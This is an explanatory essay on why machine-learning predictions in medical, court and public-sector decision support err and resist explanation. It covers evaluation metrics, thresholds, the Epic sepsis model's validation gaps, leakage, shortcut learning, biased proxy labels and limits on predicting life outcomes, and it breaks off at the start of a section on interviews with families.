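# Why AI predictions are fallible and hard to explain, and what follows for decision support

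## How a model's prediction becomes part of a human decision

A decision support system gives a prediction or recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients who may deteriorate, courts to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or reoffend, and public agencies to choose which cases to look at first. Many of these systems make their predictions using machine learning, a family of methods that extract statistical patterns from records of past cases. Some of these predictions are wrong, and it is often hard to find out why a model made a particular prediction. How much harm this does depends a good deal on how the person uses the advice.

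The practice is already common in medicine. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and fewer than half used it to recommend treatments. Tools that write text are newer, and *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) puts their adoption at 31.5% of hospitals in 2024. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a survey showing that doctors' own use of AI has since risen sharply, and that many now use it in making clinical decisions while worrying about its accuracy.

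*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists four conditions a program must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device under US law. The program must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of the recommendation, so that nobody relies primarily on the software. A program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray is therefore a regulated device, even though it also supports a decision in the everyday sense. The condition about independent review can be met only if the recommendation has a basis a clinician can review, which is doubtful for some models.

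### From past cases to a score

Training starts from a table of past cases. Each row holds the characteristics someone recorded about the case (age, test results, previous convictions) and what happened afterwards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, write X for the recorded characteristics, Y for the outcome and f for the formula that predicts Y from X. Training tries many versions of f on the past cases and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error. When a new case arrives, staff or the record system supply its X, and f returns a risk score, for example a 65% probability that this arrestee will reoffend.

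The formula can be very simple. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use when deciding on release before trial, adds up points for nine factors. The points appear to come from logistic regression, which gives each factor a fixed weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. Its developers seem to have rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easier. Pennsylvania's parole board has used a more elaborate method, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than the older methods. Machine learning brings its largest gains with images, sound and text, whereas a court's risk data are usually a few columns about age, record and employment. The elaborate models are also more opaque, meaning it is harder to find out why they produced a given output.

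The person who receives the score has information that the model lacks. A judge may notice remorse, or a gang tattoo, that is not in the model's data. The judge may also be tired or react to the defendant's manner, and neither predicts much about what the defendant will do. The case for leaving the decision with a person depends on the hope that the useful extra information outweighs this noise.

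### The forms advice takes

When a laboratory analyser reports a potassium level, the doctor works out what it means. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that AI systems supply the interpretation itself, which enters the doctor's thinking directly. This interpretation can take quite different forms.

The simplest way to present a prediction is to flag part of an image, such as by drawing a box around a possible polyp during a colonoscopy. The doctor can then look at the spot and judge. A risk score gives the doctor less to examine, because "30% risk of sepsis" doesn't identify a place on the body or, by itself, give a reason. A ranking sorts cases by score, and staff work down the list until they run out of time, so who counts as high risk depends on the number of staff.

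Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on text and answer in fluent prose. They can write a recommendation and include reasons for it. In one FDA example, software drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, and a professional should then review, revise and finalise the plan. A draft like that may contain a dozen statements to check but no probability. Measuring how often such advice is right requires someone to decide first what the right answer would have been.

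### How often the advice is right

Counting is easier for a flag. In an invented example, a ward system screens 1,000 patients for one illness, which 50 of them have.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. A nurse who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is that this patient is ill. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are true cases. Here it is 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten flags are false alarms even though sensitivity and specificity are both high.

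There are nineteen healthy patients for every ill one, so a small error rate among the healthy produces more flags than a high success rate among the ill. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 160 true flags and 80 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 67%. If only 5 were ill, there would be 4 true flags and roughly 100 false ones. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the outcome, which nobody knows yet, while the positive predictive value is conditional on the flag, which the user can see.

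Accuracy, the share of all cases the system classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The invented system gets 895 of 1,000 right. A system that never flagged anyone would get 950 right but miss all 50 people it should have flagged.

All these figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the system flags a case, but the AUC ("area under the curve") does not. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The ward's 50 ill and 950 healthy patients can be paired in 50 × 950 = 47,500 ways, and an AUC of 0.9 would mean that the ill patient has the higher score in 42,750 of those pairs. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools.

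The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether the probabilities themselves are right. Calibration is the agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the outcome happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients with a stated risk of 30% will turn out to be ill. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women its AUC was a high 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than the sum of its probabilities. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but would steer women at extremely high risk away from the surgery they needed.

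### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold on the invented ward, and sensitivity rises to 90% while specificity falls to 80%. The system now finds 45 of the 50 ill patients and flags 190 healthy ones. Five more patients get help, but there are 95 more false alarms, or 19 for each additional patient helped. The hospital can calculate this ratio from the data, but the data can't determine whether it is acceptable. Most people would probably accept it if a flag leads to a cheap blood test, but they might not if it leads to an operation or, in a court, to a night in jail.

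Decision theory gives a formula for the probability at which intervening becomes worthwhile. If B is the benefit of intervening on someone who has the condition and H is the harm of intervening on someone who does not, then intervening at probability p is worthwhile when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the threshold t, so t/(1 − t) = H/B. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10% for ADNEX when choosing between advanced and conservative surgery, which implies that the benefit of advanced surgery for a woman with cancer is nine times its harm to a woman without. Van Calster and colleagues, drawing on discussions with clinicians from several countries, put the range of reasonable thresholds at 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses the 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, compared with up to 1.5 at 40%.

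Whether using ADNEX is better than giving everyone advanced surgery depends on how a hospital weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary operation. With a 10% cut-off, ADNEX classed 578 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer, and 316 as low risk, of whom 20 had cancer. Compared with giving everyone advanced surgery, using the model spares 296 women an unnecessary operation but misses 20 cancers. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, sparing 296 women makes up for missing about 33 cancers, so using the model is better. If it is nineteen times as bad, sparing them makes up for missing fewer than 16, so operating on everyone would be better than using the model with that cut-off. A hospital with those values would lower the cut-off.

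A common shortcut is to pick the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. Van Calster and colleagues reject this because it treats the two as equally important, which in medicine they almost never are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold in court "a normative rather than an empirical matter". With a lower threshold, courts detain more people who would not have offended and release fewer who would. Strict and lenient judges already differ over which error they would rather make.

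Sometimes no threshold satisfies everybody, because moving it to address one objection makes another worse. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a study of US veterans, describes two criticisms of such models. The first is that most patients above the threshold will never die by suicide, and intervening may expose them to needless intrusion or coercion. The second is that most suicides occur among patients below the threshold, whose scores may falsely reassure their clinicians.

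### Statistical rules and expert judgement

Institutions have reasons to want such tools despite the false alarms. Unaided experts make many mistakes. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million adult outpatients a year in the United States. Fatigue does not affect a formula, which returns the same score for the same input every time. Formulas also have a long research record. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish the clinical method, in which a person weighs the information informally, from the mechanical method, in which an equation does. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, had already compared the two in a 1954 book covering twenty studies that forecast outcomes from academic performance to parole violations. According to *Implementation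 of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic methods, the statistical predictions consistently did better than skilled people, and clinical psychologists met the result with hostility.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a modern example, bail decisions, in which how well algorithms compare with judges varies with the tool. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. But Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the Public Safety Assessment misclassified more defendants than judges working alone did, and that its recommendations on cash bail were needlessly harsh.

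In medical diagnosis, the advantage of statistical rules over clinicians' judgement mostly disappears. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) gathered 31 studies with 46 comparisons between a statistical rule and clinicians' judgement of the same patients. The rule and the clinicians missed a similar proportion of diagnoses in 36 of the comparisons. The rule missed more in 8, and in 2 it missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Most of the studies had weaknesses, some of which probably made the rules look better than they were.

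Sanders and colleagues suspect that many of the differences they found come from different thresholds. One study of 8,138 emergency patients with a suspected clot in the lung fits this explanation well. Doctors had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 69%, while a rule known as PERC had 96% and 25%. The rule missed fewer clots but flagged more patients who didn't have one, which a more cautious threshold would produce even if the rule were no better informed than the doctors.

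Newer methods have not settled whether rules beat experts. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, a random forest predicted which patients would stop treatment for self-injury with 67% accuracy, while clinicians managed 63%, a difference well within chance. It is safer to conclude from all this that rules usually match experts than that they beat them. That may be enough for an administrator, since a formula that performs as well as a specialist costs much less to consult.

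### Accepting and rejecting advice

Nearly all of these studies compare the formula with the person. Decision support combines them, and the result can be better or worse than either alone. The advice may be right or wrong, and the person may accept or reject it.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

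Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking, is one cause of over-reliance.

How often staff follow a system is a poor guide to which of these errors they make. Of the 135 flags on the invented ward, 40 are right. One nurse accepts 32 of the right flags and 35 of the wrong ones. Another ignores the patients and accepts about half the flags at random, 20 of them right and 47 wrong. Both have accepted 67 flags, so an auditor who looked only at acceptance rates could not tell the nurses apart. The first nurse spared 60 healthy patients a false alarm but also rejected correct flags for 8 ill patients. Whether that is better than accepting every flag depends on how bad each error is.

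Sánchez suggests that a clinician using the system well might form a view before consulting it, treat its output as one piece of evidence, and investigate when the two disagree. At the other end of what Sánchez presents as a continuum, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician settles any disagreement by deferring to it. Nobody has yet shown that a clinician's place on this continuum affects patient outcomes.

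The table also fits yes-or-no flags better than risk scores. A flag on a healthy patient is wrong, but a stated risk of 30% isn't wrong just because the patient stays well, since seven in ten such patients should. One case can therefore seldom show whether a person was right to trust a risk score. Checking that requires the records of many similar patients.

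## Why a model that tests well can fail in use

Developers usually test a model by measuring its AUC or positive predictive value on past cases kept out of training. A good result means that the model works on new cases from the same dataset. It doesn't establish that the next hospital's patients resemble those in the dataset, that the recorded outcome is the one that matters, or that none of the inputs revealed the outcome. A model can have any of these faults before a nurse or judge sees its scores.

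### Dataset shift and the Epic Sepsis Model

Dataset shift is a difference between a model's training data and the cases it is used on. *Bridging the gap*, a review of machine learning in the public sector by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, describes two forms. The inputs can change, as when an agency trains a model in one region and uses it in another where people are older or poorer. The relationship between inputs and outcome can also change, which is harder to deal with because the same characteristics now imply a different risk. A model trained on ten-year-old records to predict unemployment may have this problem. Sometimes the model itself causes the shift, for example when people trying to evade a fraud detector learn what it flags and change their behaviour.

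The best-known medical case involves sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want early warning. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that gives every inpatient a new sepsis score several times an hour, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the model on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63.

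At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Doctors had already given prompt antibiotics to all but 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged, so it flagged about 38 patients for each one it could have helped.

Dataset shift may explain part of the gap, since Epic had trained the model at three other organisations. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gives two further reasons in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The two groups had therefore measured success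 against different definitions of sepsis. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated, but he thought its definition was of little use to a hospital.

The gap also appeared outside Michigan and in models that predict outcomes other than sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside evaluations of five Epic models, including ones for readmission and missed appointments. It found AUCs that were lower than Epic's own and varied widely between studies.

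### Leakage

Leakage happens when a model gets information during testing that it would not have in use. In the simplest case, the same patient appears in both the training and test rows, so the model can score well by recognising the patient. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. When they corrected the errors in several studies that predicted civil wars, the complex models lost their apparent advantage over logistic regression.

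Leakage can also come from the timing of the data. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the score can rise because of that suspicion. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. They evaluated the same model three times, each time using only scores from an earlier part of the stay.

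| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians were treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The excellent-looking result in the first row includes scores from after patients already had sepsis. In the last row, which is the one that matters for an early warning, the model ranked patients no better than chance. About 4.9% of all hospitalizations involved sepsis, so a 5% chance of sepsis after a flag is roughly what a doctor could have assumed without one.

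Part of this fall occurs because the record contains few test results early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further over the same interval, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it depended more on what clinicians had already done.

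### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. The new version beat the first at every site. For comparison, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

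| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value | Encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 1.8% |

The thresholds differ a lot between hospitals, even after local training. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. MetroHealth has the best AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth. The model did worst at the two referral centres, whose patients have more complicated illnesses and often develop sepsis later in their stay.

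The table also leaves some patients out. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the hospital would have no usable warning for them, whatever the AUC for the rest.

The new version seems to depend much less on leakage. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first acted, the AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy silently on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts, so its scores could not influence the staff. Its AUC was 0.89 under the sepsis definition used in its training. The AUC didn't fall when they excluded scores from after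 the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

Two more of their results show how much an AUC depends on the tester's choices. Changing the definition of sepsis raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94 with the same model and the same patients. The mix of patients also mattered. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients were never likely to have sepsis. Ranking them below a very sick patient is easy, and these easy rankings raise the AUC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

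Another problem is that a patient who stays a week gets hundreds of scores, but evaluators usually keep only the highest one from before the onset of sepsis, or from the whole stay if there was no sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with an hour-by-hour evaluation of 31,951 hospitalizations around Boston. The usual method gave an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. Checking each hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The usual method doesn't count early false alarms in patients who develop sepsis days later. Its results also look better because healthy patients have short stays and leave before they can set off many alarms.

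The contrast is probably extreme, because Tuttle and colleagues used a copy without local training. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 for their local copy when they judged single scores over the next eight hours. Still, nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the hourly count is closer to their experience. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy for alert fatigue, reduced the AUC in Boston to 0.53, because an early false alarm could suppress a later true alarm.

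According to Wong and colleagues, Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

### Shortcut learning

A model can also fail at a new hospital because of shortcut learning, in which it uses a cue that goes along with the outcome in the training data but has no medical connection to it. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) is the classic demonstration. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images had a pneumonia label, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

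Most of the high score could have come from telling the two hospitals apart. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If one pneumonia image and one clear image are drawn at random from the full collection, there is about a 73% chance that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the clear one from NIH, and the program ranks that pair correctly. There is a 2% chance of the reverse, which it gets wrong. In the remaining 25% of cases, both images come from the same hospital, and the program ranks them at random. That gives an AUC of about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

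Their network could certainly have used the rule, since another network they trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the two places. When they tested the pneumonia model within each hospital, where the rule is useless, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. They also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The model did about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals it was trained on when the rates were equal, but very unequal rates made it better at those two hospitals and worse in Indiana. The Indiana data contained just 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the loss there is uncertain, but the experiment makes the cause fairly clear.

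Many early research models for detecting Covid-19 in X-rays were trained on Covid images from one set of sources and Covid-free images from another, so any difference between the sources also separated the Covid images from the Covid-free ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models with 408 Covid images, many of them cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 Covid-free images from NIH. On X-rays from Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance. To find out what the models were using, the researchers took the small letters that mark a patient's left or right side and swapped them between images. A marker in the style common among Covid images raised the predicted odds of Covid.

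DeGrave and colleagues found that even testing a model at another hospital can miss shortcuts. The patient's position differed between Covid and non-Covid images in both of their collections, so a model that used it would still score well on outside data.

Later work has looked for shortcuts more directly. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues blacked out parts of chest X-rays from a large Spanish collection. Models trained on whole images did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. A few conditions leave signs outside the lungs, such as an enlarged heart, but the result also held for pneumonia. They found much less of a problem in eye photographs, where models did little better than chance without the part of the eye that doctors examine for glaucoma. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that adds a realistic abnormality to an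 X-ray. Adding a single abnormality changed the predictions for unrelated diseases in every model tested. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia.

Larger models have not removed the problem. Foundation models are large networks that developers train on huge collections of images and then adapt to particular tasks. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), Edwin de Jong and colleagues examined ten that analyse tissue slides, and all ten strongly encoded which medical centre a slide came from. When a model misclassified a cancer, it tended to confuse the slide with slides of other cancers from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a later comparison of 20 such models by Kömen and colleagues found none fully robust to these differences.

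However, finding a hospital's signature in a model's internal data does not prove that the model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this point and describes how Zhang filtered the signature out of one pathology model. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, close to guessing, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so that model evidently didn't need the signature to detect disease. Better data also help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in a popular Covid collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

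### Underspecification

Many different formulas can tie for the smallest error on past cases; they agree on cases like those in the table but may disagree on others. The early Covid collections are an extreme example, because "has Covid" and "comes from the Covid source" fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained several copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The copies did about equally well on the ordinary test, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

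A developer therefore can't use the ordinary test to choose which copy to release. Someone has to guess how the cases in use will differ from the test cases, collect examples, and test the copies on those. A buyer who retrains a model every year has the same problem, because the new copy may match the old one's AUC and still behave differently on unusual patients.

### Proxy labels and selective labels

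The right test cases would reveal all the faults described so far. An error in the recorded outcome is harder to detect because the test cases contain it too.

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of the outcome that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial program that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as additional nursing and easier appointments. The hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients, but the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Cost is easy to find in insurance records and usually rises with illness.

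The audit covered 49,618 patients, of whom 6,079 were Black and the rest white. Black patients had lower medical costs on average than equally sick white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. The program correctly predicted these lower costs, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the score where the program automatically selected patients for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

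Checking the program's predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the bias, because Black and white patients with equal scores went on to have about equal costs. The predictions were well calibrated for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues could see that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores only because they also had diagnoses and test results. They estimated that selecting patients by illness would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the developer to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with equal scores fell by 84%. The model's design was otherwise the same, so the choice of label caused most of the disparity in this case.

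Policing has a similar problem when models use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe how this can create a feedback loop. A model marks a neighbourhood as high-risk, more police go there, and they make more arrests whatever the true crime rate. If the agency then retrains the model on those arrests, it rates the neighbourhood as even riskier.

Selective labels are a different problem. The label may be accurate, but it exists only for some people, and earlier decisions determined which ones. A court can observe whether a defendant commits a new offence before trial only if a judge released that defendant. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and the judge releases the 60 who have family in the courtroom. Six of them reoffend, or 10%. The other 40 have less support, and 16 of them would have reoffended if released. A model that has no column for family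 support learns that defendants with this record have a 10% risk, but the true figure for the whole group is 22%. If the court then releases all of them because of the score, more than twice as many will reoffend as the model predicted, and no test on past releases could have revealed the error.

The bias depends on the judge having useful information that the model lacks. If the judge had picked the 60 by mood, the released defendants would be a fair sample, and the model's estimate would be about right. Nobody can tell which is true from the released defendants alone. The bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to deal with this. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could take the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and check which of them the algorithm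 would have jailed. This avoids guessing about people whom nobody released, but it works only where cases are assigned roughly at random.

Sepsis models have the same problem on a smaller scale. The definition that Wong and colleagues used requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counts as not having sepsis, and a model that flagged that patient would be marked wrong.

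### Exam scores of language models

Similar problems affect the medical exam scores that developers report for LLMs. The questions are often public, so a model's training text may have included them or close variants. Even if it didn't, exam questions have regular patterns that a model can learn instead of the medicine.

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) tested this by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions from a standard medical benchmark with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions and kept the 68 that still made sense. A model that works through the case should reject the wrong options and choose the new one. All six models tested lost accuracy, from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to 38 for Llama 3.3.

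Part of that drop may reflect a harder task, since ruling out every other option is harder than recognising a right answer. The two models built to reason at length before answering dropped the least, which suggests that the others relied more on recognition. All six models are now old, so the size of the drops is a poor guide to current systems. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a related weakness in newer models. Trivial changes to the wording could change leading models' answers, and the models often answered questions about medical images correctly after the researchers had removed the image. As with the X-rays without lungs, those correct answers must have come from something other than the relevant evidence.

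The models may still know medicine, but a score of 90% on an exam doesn't mean they would be right about 90% of patients, because each exam question lists five options, one of them correct, and no such list is available for a real patient.

### Why one clinician seldom notices

Some faults are visible in a single case. If a program draws a box around the letter in the corner of an X-ray, a radiologist will see that something is wrong. Sánchez writes that clinicians can recognise an outright contradiction at the bedside, but that routine use did not reveal the poor calibration of the first Epic model.

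It is hard for staff to tell from their own experience that a system is less accurate than they believe. Suppose a nurse believes that 24% of a system's flags are right, and the true figure is 12%. After following up ten flags, the nurse has about a two-in-three chance of having found no more than one real case. But that would happen about a quarter of the time even if the true figure were 24%, so ten flags are too few to tell. By the time there have been a hundred, they are spread over months and several colleagues. Patients the system missed are even harder to count, because it didn't flag them and nothing connects their later illness to the software.

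Even remembering every case wouldn't help a user notice other faults. A doctor who sees a Black patient and a white patient with the same care-management score has no reason to compare their chronic conditions, and any difference between two patients could have many causes. A radiologist who agrees with a correct reading of pneumonia can't tell whether the model relied on the lungs or on traces of the hospital's scanner in the image. A judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Finding these faults took tens of thousands of records and, for the care-management program, a measure of illness that its score did not include.

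## Why some outcomes are hard to predict for one person

Even if a developer fixed every fault described so far, the model would still make mistakes, because people with identical records go on to have different outcomes. Better engineering can't remove that part of the error, so it helps to know how large it is.

### Noise, bias and variance

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, start with a group of people who have the same values for every recorded characteristic X. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error for anyone in that group is the group's average outcome, m(X). A model's prediction f(X) can therefore miss a person's outcome Y for two reasons: the person differs from the group average, or the model has learned the group average badly. Statisticians often split the second kind of error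 into bias and variance, so that

expected squared error = noise + squared bias + variance.

| Part | Formula | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | E[(Y − m(X))²] | Recording more or better information about each person |
| Squared bias | E[(f̄(X) − m(X))²] | A more suitable type of model |
| Variance | E[(f(X) − f̄(X))²] | More training cases, or a simpler model |

E stands for an average over people and training samples, and f̄(X) is the average prediction the developer would get by training the same kind of model on many different samples.

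Suppose that 30% of the families with a certain record later lose their home. If Y is 1 for those families and 0 for the others, the best prediction is 0.3. Its squared error is 0.49 for three families in ten and 0.09 for the other seven, which averages to 0.21. This average is the noise. Suppose also that half of the possible training samples produce a model that predicts 0.35 and half produce one that predicts 0.45. The average prediction is 0.40, so the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0025. The total expected squared error is 0.2225, and eliminating both bias and variance would only reduce it to 0.21.

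Lundberg and colleagues call the noise "irreducible error". The name is a little misleading because the noise is fixed only as long as X stays the same. Some of it may be pure chance, and some may come from facts that nobody recorded.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of how well anyone can predict people's lives used a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families, and later the children and their teachers, at intervals from birth to age 9, and had just collected another round of data at age 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition to predict results from that round before its release. Entrants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families.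 They had to predict the same outcomes for families whose results they had not seen. The outcomes were the child's grades and "grit", whether the household had been evicted or had experienced material hardship, and whether a parent had been laid off or had entered job training.

The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. They scored each entry by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every family the average. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the winners and beat many entries. Three of its variables described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured at age 9.

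Poor technique is unlikely to explain the low scores. The teams used varied methods, yet the predictions in the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry's were to the truth. The teams also tended to fail on the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes, such as a child getting very low grades or the household losing its home.

### What the models missed

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said that either luck matters a great deal in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). To investigate, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose child's grades were far from the winning model's prediction.

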